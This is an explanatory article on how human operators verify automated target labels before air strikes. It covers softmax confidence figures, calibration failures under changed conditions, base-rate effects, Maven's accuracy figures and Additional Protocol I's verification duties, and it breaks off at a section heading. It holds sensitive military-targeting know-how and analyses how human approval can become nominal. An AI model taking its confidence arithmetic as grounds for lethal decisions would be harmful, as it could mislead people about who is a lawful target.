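# Human verification of automated target identification before an air-to-ground attack

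## What happens between an automated identification and an attack?

Armed forces use software to search aerial and satellite imagery for things they may want to attack. The software marks an object and gives it a label, such as "rocket launcher". This label is an automated identification, and it often comes with a confidence figure, usually between 0 and 100 per cent. Someone then has to decide whether to attack. Verification, which ought to come before that decision, means establishing that the specific object is a lawful military target.

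In a hypothetical wartime case, a drone circles over the edge of a small town and sends video to a control room. Software draws a box round a vehicle parked beside a warehouse and labels it a rocket launcher, at 90 per cent confidence. The operator, who controls the weapon, has about two minutes before the vehicle is likely to drive under cover. Nobody in the room has seen the vehicle before, and it could be a launcher or a lorry carrying pipes.

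The hurry in the story is realistic. US military doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should operate, lists multiple rocket launchers among the targets that may require an immediate response because they endanger friendly forces or offer only a brief chance to attack (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Joint Publication 3-60*, 2018).

### From a box on a screen to a decision

Armed forces divide the process in different ways. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* has six steps for urgent targets: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A slightly different division is more useful for following what people know at each point and who is supposed to know it.

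| Stage | Question | Who usually acts | The launcher case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is something there? | Software, with an analyst watching the feed | A box appears round a vehicle |
| Classification | What type of thing is it? | Software; an analyst accepts or corrects the label | "Rocket launcher", 90 per cent |
| Identification | Which one is it, and whose? | Analyst and operator, with other sensors and reports | Is this the launcher that fired this morning? |
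| Verification | Is it a lawful target, and whom else would a strike harm? | Analyst and operator, with a legal adviser | What is it doing here, and who is in the warehouse? |
| Approval | May this attack go ahead? | Commander, or whoever holds the delegated authority | Yes, no or not yet |
| Attack | Is this still the thing the commander approved? | Operator | Release the weapon or hold it |

When the label appears, the software has dealt with the first two rows. The label "rocket launcher" doesn't contain the information needed to conclude that the launcher is the enemy's, or the further information needed to conclude that it is a target, although it is easy to read both into the label.

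The US Air Force describes three levels of combat identification: whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, its intent. A classifier trained to recognize launchers by their shape determines only the second, so it could correctly label a launcher that belongs to the operator's own side.

Identifying the individual vehicle takes another kind of evidence. Suppose a radar located a launch that morning, and someone reported the launcher driving towards the town. That would be a good reason to suspect the vehicle by the warehouse if somebody could connect it to the launcher, for example through an unbroken track. If the sensors lose the vehicle behind a row of buildings, a second vehicle of the same type could come out from behind them and get the same label and much the same number. Under the doctrine, a team that loses the vehicle may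 have to repeat the "fix" step, in which it confirms identity and position, and possibly the "find" step.

A target's legal status depends partly on things a camera can't record. The doctrine distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which people or sensors can observe, from its functional ones, which are what it does and how much that matters to the enemy. Functional characteristics usually can't be observed directly, so analysts have to infer them, sometimes with a good deal of speculation. A warehouse, for example, may become a lawful target through its use while looking exactly as it did before. The United States treats military equipment as a military objective without further inquiry into the advantage of attacking it, so the legal question here depends mostly on whether the vehicle really is an enemy launcher. A pipe lorry does not become a lawful target because it was labelled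 a launcher. If the vehicle is a launcher, the main remaining legal question is the expected harm to civilians nearby.

The people in the third column have different powers. Legal advisers, whom the US forces call judge advocates, review targets and give counsel, but the doctrine explicitly leaves the ultimate decisions to commanders and operators. Authority to approve an attack also varies. The operator normally holds it for a mission already in the day's orders. For an unplanned target, the doctrine would delegate it to whichever control post has the best information and can talk directly to the operator, who may need clearance from a controller in another aircraft or on the ground. Certain sensitive targets are referred to a higher level.

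In practice, one small crew may do several of these jobs at once. The US Air Force notes that when an armed drone detects a target itself, finding and fixing can happen almost together, and the crew may complete the remaining steps without lengthy coordination. This saves time, but it leaves fewer people to assess the target who weren't involved in the earlier steps.

In a longer chain, each person may assume that the previous one did the checking. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story made with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional attack in which an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against a man whom software has scored as a likely fighter. The analyst looks at part of the evidence, skips the rest and confirms the score. The system then produces a report, and the command quickly signs off. The story comes from organisations that campaign on the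 issue and isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it is plausible that a person could genuinely approve an attack based on a verification that nobody finished.

### Days or minutes

How much staff can check a target depends largely on when they find it. In deliberate targeting, they select and review known targets in advance. The US Air Force schedules this work roughly 72 to 96 hours before the attack, and the results go into an order that usually covers 24 hours of flying. Dynamic targeting handles targets that staff find or confirm too late for that order, and the whole sequence may have to fit into minutes.

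According to the doctrine, both deliberate and dynamic targeting can apply to buildings and vehicles alike. Planners can schedule an attack on a mobile target if they know enough about it, and a building may become urgent overnight. "On-call" targets combine the two approaches, since staff prepare the attack in advance without fixing a time. They might watch a building for days and treat it as a target only once a particular person or piece of equipment arrives. They may then have a thorough file on the building but have learned of the arrival that triggers the attack only a few minutes earlier.

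The launcher case is dynamic because nobody expected the vehicle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the same general standards of diligence and rigour apply to both kinds of targeting, though staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the attack. They count a target as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. The rule is sensible because unnecessary detail protects nobody, but it leaves people in a hurry with a hard judgement about which details they can do without. They may not need to know the launcher's exact model, but they do need to know whether the vehicle is a launcher at all.

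The main way to save time is to run steps in parallel. The US Air Force recommends that commanders consider running the steps of dynamic targeting simultaneously, and says that the "target" step, which includes checking legal restrictions and lists of protected sites, can be the longest. In the launcher case, one person might be choosing a weapon and another seeking approval while the analyst is still looking at the vehicle. By the time anyone doubts the identification, several people may have done work that assumes it is correct.

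The two-minute deadline comes from the "fix" step, when staff estimate the target's "window of vulnerability", the time during which they can still attack it. Everyone else works to that estimate. It is a forecast of what the vehicle will do, so it could be too long or too short, and it doesn't depend on how long a proper check would take.

Having days to prepare does not guarantee a sound result either. Slow processes rely on stored records, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute, suggests that faulty historical data led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

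### Advice, approval and veto

The software in the launcher case is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends but, unlike an autonomous weapon system, does not itself apply force. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says autonomous weapon systems are commonly described as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. These weapons took up most of the international discussion of military AI for a decade. Since 2023 the discussion has widened to other uses, and reports from Gaza and Ukraine drew policymakers' attention to decision support in particular. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (June 2025) compares the two technologies across the phases of targeting.

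*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) separates decision-support software that processes intelligence from software that nominates or recommends targets. Marking a vehicle as a launcher belongs to the first kind. If the software also puts the vehicle on a list of things to strike, it is doing the second, and people later in the process receive a recommendation as well as an identification.

There is also a difference between a person who must approve each attack and one who can only intervene. Suppose the operator is distracted or undecided and the two minutes run out. If the attack needs approval, the vehicle drives away, but if the weapon goes ahead unless somebody stops it, the vehicle is destroyed. By the usual definition, the second arrangement is an autonomous weapon with a supervisor, even though a human watched throughout. An official could truthfully say that either arrangement has a human "in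 the loop", so the phrase leaves out the important point, which is whether the attack goes ahead when the human does nothing.

US policy doesn't settle how much the human must do. Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's 2023 directive, which requires that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. In the same report, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, tells senators that humans make the decisions and that AI does not make lethal ones. His statement may well be accurate about approval, but it doesn't establish how much the approving person looked at.

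### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System is the most prominent current example of decision support. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to apply image-recognition software to surveillance footage. According to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees revolted, and the data company Palantir became the main supplier.

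Maven has since grown well beyond image recognition. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the government owns the platform and Palantir develops it. Maven combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery, maps and other feeds. RUSI says it hosts many separate tools. Some detect and classify objects, while others match weapons to targets, estimate harm to civilians or assess the results of a strike. In a demonstration that Lyngaas describes, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, showed Maven identifying potential targets and moving them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

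According to earlier reports, Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but Il Foglio reported that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic with OpenAI by late September 2026. The change has limited bearing on the launcher case because Maven was recognising objects in imagery years before it had a language model.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, took place between those dates. Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and Terrill reports that officials claim more than 2,000 were struck in the first 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes.

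Many teams work at the same time, and planners may have prepared many of the targets well in advance, so it doesn't follow that somebody had three minutes to check each one. The totals also come from officials, who offered them as evidence of success, and they count targets struck without giving the share that people had identified correctly. RUSI considers the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. Public sources give a fair idea of what Maven does and at what scale, but they contain almost nothing about what an operator checks before approving a target.

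### Two errors and three choices

If nobody catches a false identification, the operator may attack the wrong target, such as a lorry mistaken for a launcher, and kill the driver and perhaps the people in a nearby warehouse. The operator may also fail to attack a real launcher, which could then drive off and fire on a town or a barracks an hour later. Because people can die either way, neither "if in doubt, don't" nor "if in doubt, strike" is adequate as general advice.

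In its doctrine, the US Air Force lists friendly fire, harm to non-combatants and breaches of the law of war among the risks of a hurried attack, and tells commanders to balance these against the risk of not attacking in time. Where the threat is grave enough, it allows the air commander to accept more risk and attack immediately upon detection. Detection is the first row of the table, so a commander who attacks at that point relies heavily on whatever produced the detection.

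Nobody can undo a mistaken strike, but a launcher that gets away is sometimes found again, especially if a drone can keep following it, although it sometimes fires before then.

The operator can proceed, abandon or pause. Proceeding means carrying out the attack, with whatever approval it needs. Abandoning means ending the attack on this target without striking. Pausing means holding the attack for a stated check, with the option to proceed afterwards. A pause without a question to answer only delays the decision, because the operator keeps looking at the same image and learns nothing new. A useful check would be to ask whether any friendly unit has a launcher near the warehouse, since the answer could change the decision.

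A pause also uses up the limited time in which the operator can act. The operator can still proceed if the answer comes back in ninety seconds, but if it takes five minutes, asking is almost the same as letting the vehicle go, unless something can keep it in view.

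## What does a single confidence figure tell the operator?

The operator in the launcher case can read "90 per cent" at once, but needs time to find out almost anything else worth knowing about the vehicle. The operator would naturally take the figure to mean that nine in ten vehicles with this label and this figure are launchers. That may well be true of the developers' test images. Whether it is also true of a vehicle beside a warehouse depends on how carefully the developers compared the software's confidence figures with its results, and on how much the town differs from the test images.

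### How scores become a percentage

A typical image classifier is a neural network, a program whose internal settings developers adjust by training it on labelled examples. For each label on its list, the network produces a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If there are n labels with scores z₁ to zₙ, the figure for the first label is:

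p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here exp(z) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The screen usually shows only the largest result.

Suppose the list has three labels, and the vehicle by the warehouse scores 5.0 for "rocket launcher", 2.4 for "lorry" and 1.7 for "bus". The exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 11.0 and 5.5, which add up to 164.9. Dividing 148.4 by 164.9 gives 0.90, so the operator sees "rocket launcher, 90 per cent". "Lorry" gets 7 per cent and "bus" 3 per cent.

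This arithmetic does not take into account how often the software is right. Doubling all three scores would raise the figure to 99 per cent, and halving them would lower it to 68 per cent. The labels would stay in the same order, so the software would make the same identifications and the same mistakes. The size of the scores is largely a by-product of training, which penalises the network for giving the correct label a low figure. Once the network labels its training images correctly, larger scores reduce the penalty further, so training pushes the figures towards 100 per cent without making any more of the labels right.

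Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 8 from each score in the example leaves −3.0, −5.6 and −6.3, and the launcher still gets 90 per cent. A vehicle that matches every label badly can therefore get the same figure as one that matches the launcher well. Because the figures must add up to 100 per cent, a vehicle whose type isn't on the list, such as a mobile crane, still gets a label and a percentage. Some detectors score each label separately, which removes the need to total 100 per cent but doesn't turn a score into a frequency either.

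### Calibration and how to measure it

The percentage becomes meaningful when somebody compares it with results. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, gives the usual definition of calibration: when a calibrated detector gives a score of 0.8, it is correct about 80 per cent of the time, and the same correspondence holds at every other score.

Testers check this by running the software on labelled images kept out of its training data, sorting its identifications into bands of similar confidence, and counting how many in each band are correct. The table shows an invented test with 1,000 identifications.

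| Average stated confidence | Identifications | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 52 | 52% | 3 points |
| 70% | 200 | 128 | 64% | 6 points |
| 90% | 400 | 324 | 81% | 9 points |
| 98% | 300 | 273 | 91% | 7 points |

An operator who had this table could read "90 per cent" as 81 per cent, at least for images like those in the test. Testers often summarise the whole table with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero for a perfectly calibrated system. They multiply each band's gap by the band's share of identifications and add the results, which here gives 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.2 points, normally written as 0.072.

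Measuring calibration is standard in machine learning but rare in work on overhead imagery. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers on geospatial foundation models, which are large networks trained on satellite or aerial images and then adapted to many tasks. None reported a calibration measure, and where the word "calibration" appeared, it referred to the sensors.

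A low ECE also does not guarantee that the confidence figure helps the operator. In a test where half the vehicles are launchers, software that labelled every vehicle "launcher, 50 per cent" would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell launchers from other vehicles. An average can hide differences between conditions. Software might show 90 per cent for both clear and hazy images but be correct on 99 per cent of the clear ones and 81 per cent of the hazy ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, the figure would be calibrated, but the risk of error on a hazy image would be 19 per cent, nearly twice the stated 10 per cent.

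Detectors have to find objects as well as name them, so testers must also decide how closely a box has to fit an object to count as correct, and whether to average over detections or over images. An image with thirty people counts as much as thirty single-person images when testers average over detections, but only as much as one when they average over images. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of detecting people in infrared drone imagery, shows that this choice fundamentally changes the estimated error. A developer's claim that a system is "well calibrated" is hard to interpret without knowing which average the testers used and on what images.

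### When conditions differ from the test

In recent measurements on undamaged images, stated confidence was quite close to observed accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues fitted a small classifier on top of each of 16 existing networks, including a simple untrained baseline, using four collections of satellite and aerial images. Average accuracy was 84 per cent and the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.04, which means that stated confidence and observed accuracy differed by roughly 4 percentage points on average.

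They then degraded the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, at five levels of severity. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use. Average accuracy fell as follows:

| Degradation | None | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

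The confidence figures mostly stayed too high as accuracy fell, which made the fall more dangerous. At level 3 cloud, the expected calibration error was above 0.2 for every network except one, and at level 5 it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Good calibration on clean images barely predicted which networks would do well under cloud. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order.

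Lehmann and colleagues tried the usual corrections. The simplest is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a single number chosen so that the confidence figures match results on a separate set of images. Dividing by 2 reduced 90 per cent to 68 per cent in the earlier example. Scaling worked on clean images, but at level 3 cloud the networks trained on overhead imagery had an average ECE of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat. A more elaborate statistical classifier roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

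Ignoring low figures didn't solve the problem either. On clean images, discarding the least confident tenth of identifications improved the accuracy of the rest, but this benefit shrank to nothing as the degradation got worse. In about one test image in ten, the degradation had clearly altered the network's internal representation and the label was wrong, yet the confidence figure was above 90 per cent. A rule to consider only identifications above 90 per cent would not exclude these errors.

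These results need care when applied to the launcher case, because the classifiers were identifying land types and whole scenes rather than individual vehicles, and the damage to the images was artificial. At level 5 the cloud covers the entire image, which any attentive analyst would notice. Changes of region, season or sensor are probably the greater danger, because they can leave an image looking clear. Lehmann and colleagues cite a benchmark with real changes of place, sensor and date, in which accuracy dropped by roughly 15 to 20 per cent. That is a much smaller drop than under the simulated cloud, but the benchmark did not measure whether confidence dropped too.

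Other work suggests that the pattern is general. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a study of calibration outside aerial imagery, reports that a classifier of handwritten and photographed digits had about ten times as much calibration error on a new collection of digits as on familiar ones. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that aerial detectors lose accuracy when the geography changes, and that existing test collections can't separate the causes. A developer may therefore know that a detector does worse in a new country without knowing whether the roads, the light or the vehicles are responsible.

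Radar recognition is closer to the launcher case, because the standard test collection, MSTAR, consists of radar images of military vehicles. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) used MSTAR to compare ways of correcting confidence figures when the viewing angle changes and training images are scarce. With a tenth of the training images, one correction method gave an ECE of 0.30, and changing a single setting reduced it to 0.06. The operator would see quite different percentages under the two settings, and nothing on the screen would show which one the developers had chosen. Lee and Kim concluded that this method was unreliable and that temperature scaling was the best of the conventional methods.

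An older US Air Force test, which Air Force Times dates to 2021, comes closest to the operator's problem. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental target-recognition program was first given images of a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then images from another sensor that showed several missiles from almost directly above. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Simpson gave no sample size and blamed the training data, so this single failure can't show how today's systems perform. It does show that a program can keep reporting 90 per cent confidence after a change of sensor has made that figure meaningless.

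### The same figure where launchers are rare

Even if the images are excellent and the software works exactly as it did in testing, the probability that a label is right also depends on the base rate, the share of vehicles in the area that are launchers.

Suppose the developers tested the software on 1,000 vehicles, half of them launchers. The software gave a confidence figure of 90 per cent for 225 launchers and 25 other vehicles. Since 225 out of 250 is 90 per cent, the figure was perfectly calibrated.

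The drone is now over a town where 1 vehicle in 50 is a launcher. Of every 1,000 vehicles, 20 are launchers and 980 are not. In the test, the system gave a confidence figure of 90 per cent to 45 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of other vehicles. If those shares are the same in the town, 9 launchers and 49 other vehicles will get that figure. Only 9 of these 58 vehicles, or about 16 per cent, are launchers.

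The calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1. Launchers and other vehicles were equally common in the test, so those odds came entirely from the image. In the town, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 49 before anyone looks at the image. Multiplying 9 by 1/49 gives odds of 9 to 49, which is a probability of 9 / (9 + 49), or about 15.5 per cent. If the test had not been half launchers, the operator's staff would first have to divide the 9 to 1 odds by the odds of a launcher in the test.

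| Share of vehicles that are launchers | Probability that a "90 per cent" launcher is one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 5 | 69% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 50 | 16% |
| 1 in 200 | 4% |

For a vehicle to have a real 90 per cent chance of being a launcher where only 1 in 50 is, the software would have to show about 99.8 per cent on the scale of the original test. Few tests are large enough to confirm that such a figure is accurate, since it allows only two errors in a thousand.

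The 16 per cent result assumes that only the base rate differs between the test and the town, so that the launchers and the other vehicles in the town each look like their counterparts in the test. This could easily be false. If the town is full of lorries carrying pipes, perhaps 10 per cent of the other vehicles would be given the same confidence figure instead of 5 per cent, and the probability would fall to about 8 per cent. If the test used deliberately difficult lorries and most of the town's traffic is small cars, the share might be 1 per cent, and the probability would rise to about 48 per cent.

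The base rate is also an estimate. Nobody counts all the launchers in a town in wartime, and the share depends on whether one counts all the vehicles in the town, only those large enough to be launchers, or only those parked near warehouses. If the true share could be anywhere from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, the probability could be anywhere from 4 to 32 per cent, still far below 90. Staff should check that the developers haven't already adjusted the figure for local conditions, because correcting it twice would greatly understate the chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

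Information such as the morning's radar report could raise the 16 per cent considerably if it is independent evidence and the base rate does not already include it.

### What the public figures for Maven mean

The most often quoted accuracy figure for a system in use is Maven's, about 60 per cent, which comes from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. The report compared Maven with soldiers at identifying tanks in various types of imagery. The soldiers were correct 84 per cent of the time, and Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow.

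Taken literally, the public figure is the share of tanks that Maven recognised as tanks. An operator who sees the label "tank" needs to know what share of those labels are correct. Suppose software recognises 60 per cent of tanks and also mislabels 5 per cent of other vehicles as tanks. If half the vehicles are tanks, 92 per cent of its "tank" labels will be correct, but if only 1 in 50 is a tank, about 20 per cent will be. The public figure doesn't include the rate of false labels, so an operator can't tell from it how far to trust a "tank" label.

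Earlier figures have the same problem. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials in the project's first year. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both figures could be correct, because they may refer to different places and measure different things. For example, a system can find most of the vehicles in a video and still draw more false boxes than correct ones.

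By 2024 the army was testing Maven regularly. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a case study of the 18th Airborne Corps, soldiers describe noticing that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed and working with its developers to improve it. The corps ran a 90-day cycle of development and testing. Its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, nevertheless gave the Maven Smart System a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. He described checks in which the software labels a tank and an analyst then confirms it. Such checks are a sensible way to find mistakes, but they measure agreement with an analyst who has already seen the software's label and may also be wrong.

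There seems to be no newer public accuracy figure. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the think tank CSIS, says that performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. But that assessment was about productivity, and found that a cell of roughly 20 people had matched the output of one with more than 2,000. A better platform could make targeting much faster even if its image labels were no more accurate.

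The 60 per cent figure is therefore too old to use as an estimate of Maven's accuracy in 2026, and there is no published number to replace it. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, argues that governments should have to show that such systems are reliable before using them, through tests that include the operators, the command structure and the time pressure. The argument is mainly about language models, but it also applies to image recognition, because a laboratory accuracy rate doesn't measure how many errors operators will miss when they have two minutes to decide.

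### Different doubts behind the same 90 per cent

The missing 10 per cent in the launcher case could have several causes, and they call for different responses.

A low confidence figure could come from a poor image or from an ambiguous vehicle. If haze or distance hides the back of the vehicle, a better view might settle the matter. If the image is sharp but the vehicle has features of both a launcher and a lorry, another minute of the same video may add nothing. The operator can't distinguish these cases from the figure alone, and the cloud experiments show that a bad image may not lower the figure at all.

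The meaning of a 55 per cent score also depends on the second most likely label, which a screen with only the top label doesn't show. If the software gives a vehicle 55 per cent for one type of launcher and 40 per cent for another, the scores may leave the type uncertain while strongly favouring a launcher of some kind. If it gives 55 per cent for "launcher" and 40 per cent for "fire engine", the doubt is about whether to attack at all.

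The software's list of labels may not include the correct one for an unfamiliar type of vehicle. If it doesn't, extra views won't correct the error, because the software can only choose again from the same wrong labels.

A good decoy will probably get a high confidence figure, because its makers designed it to look like a launcher. If the test contained no decoys, its results don't show how often the software mistakes one for a real launcher. An enemy can also alter real objects or feed the system false data, and ARI, a US policy group, warns that adversaries will exploit this. Calibration measured on ordinary traffic offers little protection against someone who is trying to produce the wrong label.

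### Ranges, sets and warnings

Developers could replace the single figure with something more informative. Each alternative answers a narrower question than its appearance might suggest.

A range, such as "79 to 96 per cent", can show how much testing lies behind a number. If the software was correct on 45 of 50 test images to which it gave a figure of 90 per cent, a standard 95 per cent interval for its true accuracy at that figure runs from about 79 to 96 per cent. With 4,500 correct out of 5,000, the interval narrows to about 89 to 91. But even the narrow range applies only to images like those tested, and over a town where launchers are rare it would be just as misleading as a single figure. Applying the base rate of 1 in 50 lowers the wider range to roughly 7 to 33 per cent.

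Developers can also build a range from several models, on the theory that disagreement indicates doubt. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but if they were trained on the same images, they may agree on a wrong label. In the experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, averaging five classifiers reduced one network's calibration error under moderate cloud but increased it under the heaviest cloud.

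Software can show the operator a set of possible labels, such as "rocket launcher or lorry", instead of a single label that leaves out the alternative. The usual method is conformal prediction. Developers take labelled images that they held back from training, measure how poorly the correct label fitted each one, and find a cut-off that would have kept the correct label for about 95 per cent of them. For a new image, the software lists every label that passes the cut-off, which may be one label if the image is clear and several if it is ambiguous.

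The guarantee is that the set will contain the correct label at least 95 per cent of the time on average. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the computer scientist Aaron Roth pointed out that this holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the old ones. The overall figure doesn't have to hold for each type of object. If nine vehicles in ten are ordinary traffic and their sets contain the correct label 99 per cent of the time, the figure for the remaining tenth could be as low as 59 per cent. Roth described methods that extend the guarantee to overlapping groups, but somebody has to name the groups beforehand. A set also can't contain a label that the software doesn't have. Because the guarantee covers all the sets together, a set containing only "rocket launcher" does not mean there is a 95 per cent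 chance that the object is a launcher.

A third option is a warning that the input is unfamiliar. The software can compare the network's internal representation of the new image with those of its training images and raise an alarm if the distance is large. Lehmann and colleagues consider this more promising than further adjustments to the confidence figure, though they leave open whether it would improve calibration. They also found that in networks trained on overhead imagery, the internal representations changed relatively little when the images got worse. An alarm based on distance might therefore be slow to react in those networks.

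Even a good alarm detects only whether an image is unusual. A real launcher in fresh snow might set it off, while an ordinary pipe lorry or a convincing decoy might not. In a new theatre, where everything is somewhat unfamiliar, it might sound all the time. Oktenli, in *Military AI*, proposes that systems show confidence only together with the conditions under which testers validated it and whether the present case falls within them. Operators could then at least tell a tested 90 per cent from an untested one. The design proposal has no experimental results and depends on developers knowing which conditions matter.

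For the launcher case, the most useful addition may be just the second label, the date and place of the test, and the share of launchers in that test. The operator's staff could then at least work out whether "90 per cent" was ever meant to apply to this town.

### What the image cannot supply

Some of the operator's questions would remain even if the probability of the label were exactly right.

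A single confidence figure doesn't show whether the information is still current. A classifier gives the same figure to a satellite image whether it is five minutes or five years old. A vehicle in the image may have left, or a building may have changed its use. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images of the school in Minab, which found that the building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A label based on the older images could have been disastrously wrong by the day of the attack, even if it was correct when the images were taken.

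The confidence figure also doesn't tell the operator who else is in the area. Object detectors don't normally estimate the probability that a space is empty, so an absence of boxes marked "person" doesn't show that nobody is there. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) examines the use of detectors' confidence scores to estimate that probability. For image regions of one fixed size, the expected calibration error was 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Recalibration reduced it to 0.002, but most of the improvement disappeared when the size of the region changed. A camera above a warehouse also can't see the people inside, however well its software detects people in the street.

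Even at 100 per cent, the confidence figure, like the label beside it, does not show whom the launcher belongs to or whether attacking it would be lawful.

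## What must be verified by law, and how sure must the attacker be?

The law of armed conflict makes the attacker responsible for finding out what the confidence figure doesn't show. The central text is the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), which covers wars between states. It requires attackers to verify the target and to stop an attack on the wrong one, and it sets rules for cases of doubt. None of these provisions gives a figure for how sure the attacker must be.

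### The treaty rules

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides to carry one out must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is a military objective, not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital, and that the Protocol doesn't otherwise prohibit attacking it.

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy rocket launcher makes that contribution by its nature. A civilian lorry may do so through its use, for example by carrying rockets to the front, but only while that use lasts.

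The duty covers more people than its wording might suggest. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal study of the verification duty, reports that Switzerland and Austria wanted to limit it to senior commanders when states negotiated the Protocol. The British military manual applies it even to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, if they have any discretion in how they carry out the attack. In the launcher case, the duty would then cover the commander and any operator with such discretion. Whether it covers the analyst is less clear, although the commander's decision may depend almost entirely on the analyst's work.

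Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The drafters kept this rule separate because earlier observations might prove partly wrong or circumstances change after planning. If the analyst notices pipes on the vehicle after the commander has approved the attack, the approval doesn't entitle the operator to continue.

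An operator who merely becomes uneasy about the label hasn't yet discovered that the vehicle is a lorry, so Article 57(2)(b) may not apply. The operator must still verify the target, and the Protocol has two rules on doubt. Under Article 50(1), attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether the person is one. Article 52(3) applies only to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If attackers doubt whether such an object is being used to contribute to military action, they must presume that it isn't.

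The warehouse fits Article 52(3) well. If staff merely suspect that soldiers store rockets there, they must presume that the soldiers do not. The vehicle fits less well because the doubt is about what it is, not how it is being used. Read literally, the presumption more clearly protects a known lorry that may be carrying rockets than an unidentified vehicle that may be a lorry.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets this body of law, takes a broader approach in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It says that whenever attackers doubt whether an object is protected, they must assess whether there are sufficient indications to justify attacking it, and it considers this especially demanding for objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Under this approach, the possibility that the vehicle is an ordinary lorry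 weighs against attacking it even if Article 52(3) doesn't strictly apply.

### States outside the Protocol

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and neither Israel nor Iran is a party. All three are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as legally required. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists the duty to verify as Rule 16 and the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as Rule 19. The CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a reference page from a NATO-accredited centre in Tallinn, cites the study's rules alongside the treaty articles on precautions.

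The presumption of civilian status is less firmly established in customary law. The United States long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, and revised its military manual on this point only in 2023. A US operator therefore has essentially the same duty to verify as a British one, but the two might have received different instructions about what to do if doubt remains.

### What is feasible in two minutes

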